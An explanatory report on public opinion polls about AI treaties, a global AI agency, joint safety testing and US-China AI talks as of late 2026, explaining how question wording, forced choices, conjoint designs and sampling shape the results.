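# Public opinion on international AI agreements and global AI governance

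## What is being proposed, and how surveys ask about it

Countries could govern artificial intelligence together by treaty, through a new global body, by sharing safety tests, or in talks between the United States and China, where companies build most of the leading models. Polling firms, universities and campaign groups survey the public about these proposals, and their results can look contradictory. A public that favours an AI treaty by a wide margin in one poll may divide nearly in half in another, because the pollsters described different things or asked people to weigh different drawbacks. Readers can therefore learn little from a percentage unless they know which arrangement the pollster described and what kind of question it was.

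### Treaties, agencies, testing and talks

A treaty is the most demanding of these arrangements in law because it creates legal obligations between the states that join it, whereas a summit declaration only records what they intend. A treaty could cap the computing power that a developer may use to train one model, ban a single use of AI, such as autonomous weapons, or ban building superintelligence, a hypothetical AI far more capable than people at nearly everything. That last idea has backers in national politics. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, from the American state broadcaster, quotes a post by Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, who wants Congress to pause advanced AI development and "ban artificial superintelligence". Such a law would bind developers in only one country, which is the usual argument for a treaty.

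A global AI agency would be a standing international body that sets rules for advanced AI and inspects or licenses developers. Its advocates often model it on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that states are not diverting nuclear material to weapons. But the IAEA does not license power stations, which is left to national regulators, and when it finds a breach, it reports the state to the UN Security Council because it cannot punish the state itself. A respondent who supports "an IAEA for AI" may therefore be imagining a body with far more power than the IAEA has, or may not know what the IAEA does.

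In joint testing, several governments evaluate the safety of AI models together or share their evaluations. Testers might check whether a new model can help someone break into a computer network. In the mildest form, governments only compare methods, while a stronger version would let them stop a model's release. A short poll question can easily leave unclear which version it refers to.

Talks between the United States and China require the least legal commitment, since the two governments can talk without promising anything. The talks get attention because a treaty missing either country would leave out much of the world's most advanced AI.

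The terms of any arrangement matter a great deal. Reciprocity means that a country accepts limits only if others, above all its rivals, accept them too. Verification means checking that the parties keep the agreement, for example by sending inspectors to data centres or monitoring computing power. Enforcement covers the consequences for a party that breaks the agreement, and who imposes them. If a survey question mentions none of these, respondents have to assume their own terms, and two people who both answer "support" may have quite different agreements in mind.

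### What exists in late 2026

No binding global limit on advanced AI exists, but the United Nations has set up bodies to gather evidence and discuss governance. Its Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, co-chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, published a preliminary report on 1 July 2026, days before the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a forum for UN member states in Geneva. According to *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, the panel covered seven fields, including the science of AI, its economic effects, security and human rights. The panel also described a difficulty that any treaty would face. Governments need scientific evidence to regulate AI well, but if they wait for firm proof of a danger, they may miss the chance to prevent it.

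The most recent push came on 23 November 2026 at the Bridgetown Special Summit on AI Safety, which the UN and Barbados co-hosted. UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on member states to develop "within the next year" a multilateral framework for managing AI risks with "independent and credible oversight", according to The Times of Israel's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026). dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework* reports a more modest request to reporters at the close of the summit, where he asked governments to "begin discussions" on such a framework. This suggests that governments had not yet agreed on a cap.

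The framework the UN chief described is closer to joint testing than to a ban. *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards* (2026), from the Emirati state news agency WAM, mentions comparable assessments, common terminology, shared lessons from serious incidents, and help for countries that want to test AI in their own conditions. President Emmanuel Macron of France went further in a video message. According to dpa-AFX, he said that 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed the Paris Call for AI Security, and argued that companies should have to accept its principles to gain access to markets. That requirement would be a form of enforcement, but so far it is only a proposal.

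The United States and China have been more active, but have agreed on little in writing so far. They held their first AI dialogue in September 2026 as part of their regular trade negotiations, China's commerce ministry announced (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). On 25 September the White House made the dialogue a standing one, to meet again by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). Beijing published its own text a day later. The two texts, both quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are nearly the same. Each provides for an exchange of views on risks and benefits and a channel for the two governments to communicate about AI incidents. But the American text uses "Super Intelligence" where the Chinese one uses "AI". The Trump administration uses "super intelligence"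 to mean AI of any kind, not the hypothetical machine that researchers mean by the word. Anyone who polls Americans about a ban on superintelligence now has to account for respondents who know the term only from the president.

US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the US and China to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). After President Trump met President Xi in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said the two leaders had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網, in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* ("The China–US AI dialogue gets under way"), gave 27 November as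 the date of the next round of talks.

None of this amounts to a treaty, and verification and enforcement are still missing. VOA reported that the military understanding does not appear in any written statement from the talks, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that public statements do not identify who would staff the incident channel or what steps would follow an alert.

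The American government is also against global rules in principle. VOA quotes Trump as opposing "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, and The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* describes the accord he had technology executives sign in September as resting mainly on self-regulation. Governments might heed public opinion on AI agreements because treaties often need the consent of a legislature, whose elected members answer to voters. But they might also ignore it, since few people may base their vote on the issue, and a leader who fears losing the lead to a rival can discount a poll in which respondents give up nothing by saying yes.

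### The kinds of question

Pollsters call a single question an item. The examples that follow are invented.

The most common type of question is the support-or-oppose question, which states one proposal and asks whether the respondent favours it: "Would you support or oppose an international treaty that limits how powerful AI systems can become?" It costs little to ask, and a pollster can repeat it word for word in other years and countries. Its weakness is that it presents a benefit without any drawbacks. The example leaves out whether China would sign, who would inspect, and whether anyone's job or pension depends on the companies that the treaty would restrict. People also tend to agree with whatever proposal a pollster puts to them, especially on matters they have never thought about. Results also depend on how pollsters treat "don't know" answers. If 45% support the treaty, 20% oppose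 it and 35% are unsure, a pollster who counts everyone can report 45% support, while one who leaves out the unsure can report 69%.

In a forced choice, the respondent must pick between two competing goals or policies. A survey might ask, "Which comes closer to your view? (a) My country should agree on limits to advanced AI with other countries, even if that slows our own companies. (b) My country should develop AI as fast as it can, whatever other countries do." Support for agreement usually looks smaller when the question names a drawback like this. One question of this type produced a 51–49 split on coordinating with other countries. The pollster decides what the alternatives are, so someone who wants limits but doesn't believe they would slow anyone down has no answer that fits. The results also count weak and strong preferences equally.

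A public consultation survey gives respondents a briefing, and arguments for and against a proposal, before asking for a decision. An item might begin with a paragraph on what a global AI agency would do and what it would cost. Respondents then rate how convincing they find arguments such as "Without inspections, countries would cheat" and "Inspectors could steal our companies' secrets" before recommending that the government join or stay out. This addresses the complaint that people are answering questions about something they know nothing about. But the result is an estimate of what the public would think if everyone read the same few pages, which most people never will. That estimate depends heavily on who wrote those pages, and on whether opponents of the proposal would recognise their own case in them.

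In a conjoint experiment respondents compare whole proposals whose features vary at random. A respondent might see this pair and have to choose one:

| | Proposal A | Proposal B |
|---|---|---|
| Does China sign? | Yes | No |
| Who inspects? | A UN agency | Each national government |
| Penalty for a breach | None | Trade sanctions |

The next respondent sees a different mix of features. Because the features are combined at random, the researcher can separate the effect of Chinese membership from the effect of sanctions. The researcher could not do this by asking only whether people support or oppose the whole package.

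Researchers often report the result as a marginal mean: how often people chose proposals with a given feature, averaged over all the other features. Suppose that 400 people each judge one pair. They see 800 proposals and choose 400 of them. A coin toss decides for each proposal whether China signs, so China signs about half of them, and the choices fall out like this:

| Type of pair | Number of pairs | Chosen proposal has China signing | Chosen proposal has China not signing |
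|---|---|---|---|
| China signs both | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| China signs neither | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| China signs one of the two | 200 | 148 | 52 |
| All pairs | 400 | 248 | 152 |

China signs 400 of the 800 proposals, and people chose 248 of those, so the marginal mean for "China signs" is 248/400, or 62%. For "China does not sign" it is 152/400, or 38%. If nobody had cared whether China signs, the 200 mixed pairs would have split 100 to 100, and both marginal means would have been 200/400, or 50%. A marginal mean of 50% therefore means that the feature neither helps nor hurts a proposal.

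A marginal mean such as the 62% ranks features. It does not measure the share of people who support an agreement that includes China, or any agreement at all, because respondents must choose one proposal even if they detest both. The 62% also understates how strongly people feel about China's membership. Where the two proposals differed on China, 148 of 200 respondents, or 74%, chose the one that China signs. The pairs in which both or neither included China pulled the average towards 50%, and the marginal mean here could not have exceeded 75% even if every respondent had insisted on Chinese membership. Some researchers prevent the two proposals from sharing a feature, which raises the ceiling to 100%, so marginal means from different studies may not be comparable.

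A simpler experiment randomly splits the sample in half and gives each half a different version of one item. For example, only one version might include the words "even if China does not take part". If the halves' answers differ by more than chance would produce, the difference comes from those words. Trust questions are about an institution rather than a proposal, such as "How much do you trust the United Nations to regulate AI?" A respondent can favour a global agency but distrust the UN to run it.

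### Samples and margins of error

Survey results also depend on who answers. For a probability sample, the pollster selects people at random from the population, for example by writing to randomly chosen addresses, so that each adult has a known chance of selection. An opt-in panel consists of volunteers who signed up to take surveys, usually for small payments. The pollster picks a mix of them that resembles the country, then weights the answers, counting members of underrepresented groups for more, until the sample matches the census on characteristics such as age, sex and education. Weighting corrects only for the characteristics it uses. People who take online surveys for money may well be more comfortable with technology than neighbours of the same age and education, and this could affect answers about AI more than answers about, say, road repairs. Probability samples also have a weakness,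 because many of the people selected never reply.

A poll's margin of error covers only the error due to chance in who is sampled. For a simple random sample of *n* people in which a share *p* gives some answer, the usual 95% margin is 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). With 1,000 people and an even split, it is about 3 percentage points either way. The formula has no strict basis for an opt-in panel, because nobody knows each person's chance of being in the sample, but many pollsters report a margin anyway.

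The margin of error does not include errors caused by question wording. Suppose that 72% of respondents support "a treaty to keep AI safe" and 55% support "a treaty that lets foreign inspectors into our AI companies". With 1,000 respondents, each figure has a margin of about 3 points, but the gap between them is 17 points. A sample of 100,000 would shrink the margin on the 72% to about 0.3 points, but that figure still would not measure support for a treaty that allows foreign inspections.

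## Support-or-oppose polls on a treaty, a global agency and joint testing

Most poll questions about AI policy concern what a government should do at home. In a June 2026 survey of American voters, only one of the 35 questions was about making AI rules with other countries. There is therefore little direct evidence of what the public thinks about treaties and global bodies, and much of it dates from 2023 and 2024.

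### Who should decide about advanced AI

The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports a survey of 2,000 US adults conducted from 29 September to 5 October 2025. The institute is a think tank that argues for strong oversight of advanced AI. Respondents read short descriptions of "expert-level AI", which would match skilled professionals across a wide range of tasks, and "superhuman AI", which would far exceed the best human performance at almost any mental task. They were asked who should decide whether and how to develop each. International scientific organisations ranked first, and national government agencies came a very close second. About half of adults favoured scientific organisations, whether international or independent.

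This result shows some openness to international authority but reveals little about support for a treaty, because a scientific organisation can advise governments without having any power over them, as the UN's scientific panel on AI does. The winning answer was also both international and scientific, and the survey cannot show how much each quality appealed to respondents. Independent scientific organisations ranked third, so some respondents may have cared mainly about putting scientists in charge. *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, 2026) reports a RAND survey that also suggests openness to international authority, with multinational partnerships among the managers of advanced AI that Americans would trust most.

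The polling firm that ran the institute's survey also scored respondents on a quiz about what AI can already do. In Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), the 24% with high scores put international scientific organisations first for both expert-level and superhuman AI, while the 15% with low scores put the technology companies first for both. The 61% in between put international scientific organisations first for expert-level AI and national regulators first for superhuman AI. The low-scoring group has only about 300 people, so its exact ranking is weak evidence. Still, the pattern counts against the idea that Americans turn to international bodies because they know little about AI.

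### A treaty on superintelligence

The only direct question found on a general AI treaty comes from a YouGov poll of British voters on 18 and 19 October 2023, commissioned by ControlAI, a group that campaigns for limits on advanced AI. According to ControlAI's *Poll Reveals British Voters Overwhelmingly Favour Regulation* (2023), 60% supported "an international treaty to ban 'smarter-than-human' AI". The summary doesn't give the share who opposed the treaty or the number of people YouGov interviewed.

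In the same poll, 60% said that public policy should prevent AI from gaining superhuman abilities, not just delay it. This matches support for the treaty, which suggests that turning the ban into a treaty neither won nor lost many supporters. Respondents may have been judging the ban and paying little attention to its legal form. A later YouGov survey for the same group, of 2,344 UK adults on 16 and 17 January 2025, fits this reading. ControlAI's *2025 Poll Results* (2025) again gives 60% support for prohibiting AI that could become smarter than humans, this time in a list of domestic measures.

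The treaty was more popular among people who had voted to leave the European Union (69%) than among those who had voted to remain (60%). ControlAI concludes that people's attitudes to existing international institutions do not reliably predict what they think of new ones for AI. That may be right, but a referendum vote is a crude measure of those attitudes, and Leave voters are older on average. Older voters are more worried about AI, at least in the United States. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports that 73% of voters there aged 65 and over are more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 41% of those under 35. Older Britons might therefore have liked the ban enough to support it even if they disliked the use of a treaty.

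American polls have covered related questions, but not an international agreement on AI in general. For *AI Principles* (2026), the Future of Life Institute surveyed 1,004 likely voters through online panels on 19 and 20 February 2026, with a stated margin of error of 4.7 points. One of the principles respondents rated would prohibit the development of superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be safe and controllable and there is strong public support. 45% strongly agreed, 24% somewhat agreed, 24% were not sure and 9% disagreed. The principle doesn't mention other countries. A respondent could have pictured an act of Congress, a treaty or a promise by the companies, and someone who would accept a ban only if China accepted it too had no way to indicate that. In a University of Maryland survey with a direct question about a weapons treaty, 74% of Americans favoured a ban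 on lethal autonomous weapons, but such a ban would leave civilian AI companies largely unaffected.

### A global AI agency

Support is higher for a global agency than for a treaty. In ControlAI's 2023 poll, 78% of British voters backed a global watchdog to regulate AI and 8% opposed it. Support was similar among those who had voted Remain (85%) and Leave (81%) in the Brexit referendum.

The closest American question drew almost the same level of support as YouGov's. The Program for Public Consultation (2024), a research group at the University of Maryland, found 77% in favour of an international agency for large-scale AI projects, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. Unlike YouGov, it briefed respondents before they answered, which might have been expected to lower support. The similarity is hard to interpret, though, because the polls also differed in country, year and wording.

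Both questions also make an agency sound better than a treaty ban. "Watchdog" is a friendly word for a regulator because it suggests guarding the public and doesn't bring to mind the permits a regulator might refuse. The programme's report describes the nuclear agency as one that "regulates nuclear energy and weapons", which overstates its powers. If the briefing used the same description, it would have made the proposed body sound stronger than the nuclear agency it was modelled on.

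The Program for Public Consultation's survey also asked about a new federal agency that would enforce AI regulations and oversee development inside the United States. It found that 74% supported the agency, including 68% of Republicans and 81% of Democrats. Americans were about as willing to hand AI oversight to an international agency as to a federal one. They may not mind who regulates AI, or many of them may have treated both questions as asking whether anyone should oversee AI at all. Researchers would need to make respondents choose between the two agencies to find out which.

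### Safety testing

Pollsters have often asked about testing AI models for safety, but mostly about who should run the tests within a country. The widest survey covers nine countries. Deltapoll conducted it online for the British government's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation from 9 to 13 October 2023, ahead of Britain's AI Safety Summit. It interviewed 1,090 to 1,164 adults in each country: Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US.

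The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation's *International survey of public opinion on AI safety* found that 76% of people in the UK agreed that powerful AI should be "tested by independent experts to ensure it is safe", but 62% supported a government-backed safety institute evaluating powerful AI. In Japan, where support was lowest, the figures were 59% and 51%. Across the nine countries, the highest share was 76% for independent experts (the UK and Singapore) and 65% for a government-backed institute (Italy). The same people answered both items in the same week, so neither news nor sampling can explain the 14-point gap in the UK. The gap probably reflects doubts about governments, but it may also arise because people were agreeing with a principle in the first item and supporting an institution in the second.

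Gallup found an even larger difference in the United States, in a survey with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank concerned with American competitiveness in technology. Vigers and Lall's *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* reports that 72% of adults said independent experts should test AI systems before release, while 48% said the government should and 37% wanted each company to test its own. People could choose more than one answer.

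Wording can also increase support for government testers. ControlAI's January 2025 survey found that 82% of UK adults supported mandatory testing of advanced models by the country's AI Safety Institute, 20 points more than Deltapoll had found for a government-backed institute 15 months earlier. The public may have grown more worried between the two polls, but the later one also asked about compulsory tests for companies by a named, existing body. ControlAI, which commissioned it, is also a campaign group.

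None of these questions is about joint testing by several governments, and none mentions what a country would have to concede for it, such as letting foreign officials examine its companies' unreleased models. The findings suggest two opposite guesses about how people would answer a question on joint testing. If they distrust governments as testers, they may distrust a group of governments even more. But if they dislike testers with a stake in the outcome, they might see a panel drawn from many countries as more independent than a national agency.

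### International rules in general

The most informative recent poll question on international cooperation comes from the AI Policy Institute, an American organisation that polls voters on advanced AI. It surveyed 1,007 likely voters through opt-in online panels on 10 and 11 June 2026, with a stated margin of error of 4.2 points. The question was about "working with other countries on shared safety standards for advanced AI", which it compared to international agreements on nuclear technology and aviation safety. It also included arguments from both sides. Supporters said that the dangers cross borders and that common standards would stop companies from moving to countries with weaker rules. Opponents said that agreements could slow American development and give foreign governments influence over US companies, while China carried on without restrictions.

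The AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026) gives these results:

| | Support | Oppose | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| All likely voters | 55% | 26% | 19% |
| Democrats | 55% | 28% | 17% |
| Republicans | 49% | 33% | 18% |
| Independents | 60% | 16% | 24% |

The institute also asked the same voters about seven other proposals, including compulsory safety tests, export controls and protection for whistleblowers, and gave arguments for and against each. Support for these ranged from 59% to 71%, so shared international standards had the lowest support of the eight. They also had the highest opposition and were the only proposal that less than half of Republicans supported. Republican support was 49%, which is within the margin of error of half, because the margin for a sample of about 339 is at least 5 points. The 17-point difference in opposition between Republicans and independents is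 too large to attribute to chance.

It is less clear which agreement these voters had in mind. The question is about "other countries", but the supporters' argument is about allies and the opponents' argument is based on China staying outside. In its survey report, the institute labels the item as coordination with allies. The 55% is best read as support for an agreement among friendly countries, and someone who wants China included might have answered either way.

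Fox News asked voters about the same choice in a different form a month earlier, from 15 to 18 May 2026. Its article *Pope Leo XIV warns Silicon Valley about artificial intelligence regulation* reports that 51% wanted the United States to coordinate with other countries on AI regulation and 49% wanted it to act independently. Because those two answers add up to 100%, the comparable figure from the AI Policy Institute's poll excludes people who were unsure. Among the rest, 68% were in favour (55% of all respondents supported an agreement and 26% opposed it). The different wording therefore accounts for about 17 points. Fox's question offered acting independently as a respectable alternative, whereas the institute's respondents could only reject an agreement. The institute's question also tied the agreement to safety and named cyberattacks and bioweapons as dangers it would address.

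Gallup asked how the United States should develop AI, not how to restrain it. Of those surveyed, 42% preferred to work with a broad coalition of allies and friendly countries, 19% with a smaller group of the closest allies, and 14% alone. The remaining quarter chose none of these. Among Democrats, 58% preferred the broad coalition, compared with 30% of Republicans. That gap was 28 points, while the gap on shared safety standards in the AI Policy Institute's poll was only 6. One reason for the difference may be that Gallup let people who are wary of large international groups choose a smaller one, so they did not have to accept or reject cooperation altogether.

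Reviews of the wider literature agree that people lean towards international cooperation, but they warn against relying too much on any one figure. *What Does the Public Think About AI?* (Dreksler, Law and colleagues, 2025) reviewed surveys mainly from North America and Europe, using a database of about 1,800 questions asked between 2014 and 2023. It found general support for regulation and international governance, but low to middling trust in the companies, and often the governments, that would have to carry it out. It also found that survey results depend heavily on how pollsters frame the question, whom they sample and when they ask.

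### Why a proposal without a cost attracts agreement

When a poll asks about a single proposal, respondents can support it just because its aim, a safer world, sounds good. Their answers do not show what they would give up for the proposal or whether they would prefer another way to reach the same aim.

The Future of Life Institute's 2025 survey asked about each reason for or against developing expert-level AI separately, so respondents didn't have to choose between them. A majority called each of seven benefits a good reason to develop it (57% to 83%) and each of six risks a good reason not to (59% to 64%). Among the benefits, 60% approved of competing with other countries and 57% approved of creating new institutions for coordination and cooperation. People can consistently support both, but a government negotiating a treaty may have to sacrifice one aim for the other, and these answers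 don't show which the public would rather keep.

Many people also answer without a settled opinion. In *Key findings on public attitudes towards AI*, Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025) report that about half of respondents don't feel they understand AI, or when and how it is used. Their study, from the University of Melbourne and the consultancy KPMG, surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries between November 2024 and January 2025. Someone who feels this way may agree with a statement about superintelligence simply because agreeing is easy and polite, a tendency survey researchers call acquiescence. Brookings, an American think tank, also notes in a summary of polling research that many people hold mixed or even inconsistent views on AI.

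Researchers can estimate acquiescence by putting opposite statements to two random halves of a sample. Suppose 70% of one half agree that their country should join a global AI agency, and 45% of the other half agree that it should stay out. Both halves represent the same public, and the shares add up to 115%, so at least 15% of people would agree with whichever statement they were given, even though the two contradict each other. The published results for the treaty and agency questions above include no such test, so the effect of acquiescence on the 60%, 77% and 78% figures is unknown.

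Questions about banning more powerful AI within one country give some idea of how far a percentage can move. The following four items all went to American likely voters in 2026:

| What respondents judged | Poll | For the ban or delay | Against it, or for the alternative | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show they control it | AI Policy Institute, June | 82% | 8% | 10% |
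| Prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe and the public strongly supports it | Future of Life Institute, February | 69% | 9% | 24% |
| Ban systems more powerful than today's until research proves them safe, or have no regulation | AI Policy Institute, June | 63% | 17% | 19% |
| The same ban, or compulsory safety and security measures | AI Policy Institute, June | 21% | 66% | 13% |

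The top two items have nearly the same aim, which is to hold back AI that surpasses people until it is safe. The one with 82% agreement calls for companies to show that they have control, which sounds like ordinary caution. The one with 69% calls for a prohibition and sets two demanding conditions for lifting it. Most of the difference came from "not sure" answers and hardly any from disagreement, so the stronger wording seems to have made people hesitant rather than opposed.

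The fall from 63% to 21% is much larger, and it happened among the same respondents in the same survey. Both questions offered the same ban, but most people chose it when the alternative was no rules at all, and most preferred rules when those were the alternative. So a majority for banning superintelligence by treaty, like the one ControlAI found in Britain, could include many people who would choose a treaty on safety standards instead if the pollster offered it. The comparison is imperfect because a ban on anything more powerful than today's systems is broader than a ban on superintelligence, and may attract less support for that reason alone.

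Pollsters who favour regulation reply to this kind of criticism that support persists when they change the question. The AI Policy Institute asked about federal oversight of advanced AI in eight ways. Five questions made voters choose between oversight and a lighter approach, and three asked whether they supported a single proposal. Support ranged from 59% for government testing of national-security risks to 78% for compulsory standards when the alternative was no regulation. In every version, supporters outnumbered the other side by at least five to two. The choice questions have no "agree" option, so acquiescence cannot explain their results. Voters read the opponents' case before answering the three single-proposal questions.

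This is good evidence that most American voters want some federal oversight of advanced AI. It is weaker evidence for any particular percentage, since support varied by 19 points across the eight versions. The institute also wrote the alternatives, and some of them were easy to reject. "No regulation", for example, placed all responsibility for illegal activity on the people who use AI and none on the companies that make it. The Chicago Council on Global Affairs, a sponsor with less at stake, got a milder result when it polled Americans with Ipsos from 27 to 29 June 2025. *Americans Favor Greater AI and Quantum Regulation*, by Smeltz and El Baz, reports that a plurality (the largest group, but less than half) preferred greater regulation of AI and other advanced technologies. In the Future of Life Institute's survey three months later, 73% supported "slow, heavily regulated" development.

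The reply also does not cover international agreements, because all eight versions were about what the federal government should do. The institute asked about shared international standards only once, so its 55% result rests on a single wording. That result deserves more weight in one respect than the higher figures for a treaty or a watchdog, because voters had first read that China might continue without restrictions. But no one has yet shown that the majority would hold if the question named inspections, penalties or a particular body in charge.

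## Forced choices: coordinate or act alone, safety or a lead over China

American voters split almost evenly when a pollster makes them choose between coordinating with other countries on AI and acting alone. Much larger majorities choose caution over speed, in some polls even if it means China takes the lead. These findings are compatible, because a voter can want AI to slow down at home and still oppose giving other countries a say in it.

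### Coordinate or act independently

The best evidence on coordination is a Fox News poll of 1,002 registered voters, conducted from 15 to 18 May 2026 (Fox News, 2026). Respondents split 51% for coordinating AI regulations with other countries and 49% for acting independently. Interviewers varied the order of the two answers and pressed anyone who said "both" to pick one, and almost nobody said "don't know".

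The 2-point lead for coordination in the Fox poll is a statistical tie. The poll's margin of error is 3 points, so true support for coordination could plausibly be anywhere from 48% to 54%. The margin of error on the lead is about 6 points, because each point one side gains is a point the other loses. If voters were split evenly, slightly more than half of random samples of this size would still show a gap of 2 points or more in either direction. The gap would have closed if about ten people had changed their answers.

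Fox News reports that six in ten Democrats favoured coordination, six in ten Republicans favoured independence, and independents split 50–50. The overall result was a tie because Democrats and Republicans made up nearly equal shares of the sample, at 41% and 40%. The two parties differed by about 20 points, and the margin of error on that difference is about 7 points, with roughly 400 people in each group. This division matters more for a treaty than the national average does, because the US Constitution requires the consent of two thirds of the senators present, which in practice means votes from both parties.

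Age made much less difference. Voters under 30 were split, with 49% preferring coordination and 50% preferring to act alone, while those aged 65 and over preferred coordination by 54% to 45%. The groups are small enough that the 5-point difference in support for coordination could be due to chance.

Fox's sample is better than most in this field because the pollsters drew it at random from a national file of registered voters, and live interviewers spoke to about three quarters of the respondents. But the question didn't say which countries the United States would coordinate with, whether the rules would bind anyone, or what the country would lose by joining, so voters had to imagine these details. Voters also had to choose one side, even though they could sensibly want both. For example, Congress could pass its own AI law and then align parts of it with laws elsewhere, as governments do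 with aircraft safety.

The order of the questions may also have affected answers about AI. Voters had already been asked about the war with Iran and President Trump's recent summit with China, and 52% thought Xi Jinping had got more of what he wanted from the summit. Several other topics came in between, so any effect was probably small.

A second survey with different wording produced nearly the same result. In spring 2026, Fathom, an American non-profit that promotes independent verification of AI systems, polled the public about what they would trade for the AI policies they like. One question asked respondents to choose between international coordination on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could match people at most intellectual tasks, and the United States keeping full control of its own path. Fathom's *AI Governance* reports that 49% chose coordination and 41%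 chose control. Excluding the 10% who chose neither, 54% favored coordination, compared with 51% in Fox's survey. Republicans were the only group in Fathom's survey that preferred national control.

Fathom also found that support fell as its questions became more specific. When the question mentioned no drawback, 83% of respondents supported slowing the development of AGI until people understand the risks better. Respondents split almost evenly on international coordination to manage the slowdown, and support fell again when the question said that the United States would give up some control over its own AI decisions.

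Fathom argues for giving third-party experts a meaningful role in oversight, so it has an interest in some of its survey's results. One is the finding that 86% still considered trust and verification important "even if it slows innovation", which readers should treat with some care. The near-even split on international coordination is more believable because it doesn't help Fathom's case.

### Safety or a lead

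Pollsters have more often asked Americans whether they would accept a weaker position in the AI race in return for safety. Respondents weigh a rule or a pause in one country against the chance that another country gets ahead, with no international agreement involved.

Swartz (2026), in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, describes the most direct test. The polling company Change Research surveyed 2,702 registered voters from 3 to 7 April 2026, and a majority preferred stricter AI rules even if these might let China take the lead. Support was lower among Republicans than among Democrats and independents, but more Republicans favoured the rules than opposed them. Swartz doesn't give the size of the overall majority and refers readers to the company's data portal for the full figures. It could be 52% or 70%, a difference that matters a good deal when judging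 what voters prioritise.

Change Research had also surveyed 1,741 voters between 5 and 18 February 2026, but that survey is only background because it covered what they expected from AI. Seventy percent thought AI would make their lives somewhat or very different within five years, and more of them expected a change for the worse than for the better.

In a Fox News poll of 1,001 registered voters from 12 to 15 December 2025, about eight in ten preferred careful AI development, and two in ten preferred a rapid advance to stay ahead of countries such as China. In the May 2026 poll, Fox News asked what regulation should prioritise, without mentioning rival countries. Voters chose protecting the public, "even if it slows innovation", over promoting innovation at greater risk to the public by 80% to 19%. The split was thus almost the same whether the alternative was innovation in general or a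 lead over China, though the two questions also differ in other ways.

Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, found still higher support, with 86% of American adults in favor of requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development, and 9% opposed. This support-or-oppose question included a downside, but slower development is a vague one because few people can say what they would lose if the next model came out six months late.

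### A pause in six countries

The polling firm Public First asked about a more drastic option, pausing AI development, in a survey for the news organisation Politico. It interviewed more than 2,000 adults in each of six countries (the United States, Canada, the UK, France, Germany and Spain) from 13 to 15 September 2026, with a stated margin of error of 2.2 points. Respondents chose between pausing further development to reduce the risks, on the grounds that AI is already advanced enough, and continuing it to gain significant benefits. According to the Ukrainian news site irtafax.com, support for a pause ranged from 45.1% to 50.8% across the six countries, and support for continuing ranged from 30.6% to 39.8%.

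A pause was the most common answer in every country, but only the UK passed 50%, and by less than the margin of error. Some press accounts, such as Digi24's in Romania, nevertheless describe the result as a majority for a pause. In the United States, 48% wanted a pause (Landymore, 2026, *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*). Among Kamala Harris's 2024 voters, 58% wanted to pause and 28% to continue. Trump voters were almost evenly divided, at 44% and 40%.

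Public First then asked about falling behind other countries. In Canada and the UK, 53% accepted that their country might fall behind if this put safety first, according to topontiki.gr's *Η ανησυχία για την AI εξαπλώνεται σε όλο τον κόσμο* (2026), a Greek version of Politico's report. Nearly half of Trump voters took the opposite view, that the United States should not let itself fall behind, even if staying ahead meant taking risks.

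The Canadian and British figures are weak evidence of how Americans would choose. Neither Canada nor the UK leads the world in AI, so accepting falling behind is a much smaller sacrifice for their citizens than for Americans, who may be giving up first place to China.

The timing probably also raised the figures. Public First began interviewing the day after Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, published an essay calling on American companies to slow down together. A researcher had also recently left Anthropic and accused it of "gambling with our lives". Neil Chilson, head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute in the United States, dismissed the results as a familiar technology panic. He pointed out that in every country except Spain at least a third of respondents had rarely or never used AI, and argued that fear would fade as people experienced its benefits.

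Fathom's survey gives Chilson some support, because the heaviest users of AI were consistently the most willing to give up governance for speed. But those users were also more likely to be young, male and Republican. Using AI may have made them relaxed about it, or people who were already relaxed about it may have taken it up sooner. A pollster would have to follow the same people over time to find out.

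Americans are also less likely to choose a pause when a poll offers an option between a pause and full speed. Quinnipiac University gave respondents four options for what AI companies in the United States should do. Slowing down was chosen by 47%, and 30% chose to stop developing powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety. That 30% is 18 points below the 48% of Americans who wanted a pause in the Politico poll two weeks earlier, which offered only a pause or carrying on, so some pause supporters in that poll would probably have settled for a slowdown. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), on a poll with YouGov from 16 to 18 September, likewise concludes that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it. In June, most of the AI Policy Institute's voters had also abandoned a ban once they could choose compulsory safety measures.

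### Who people think is ahead

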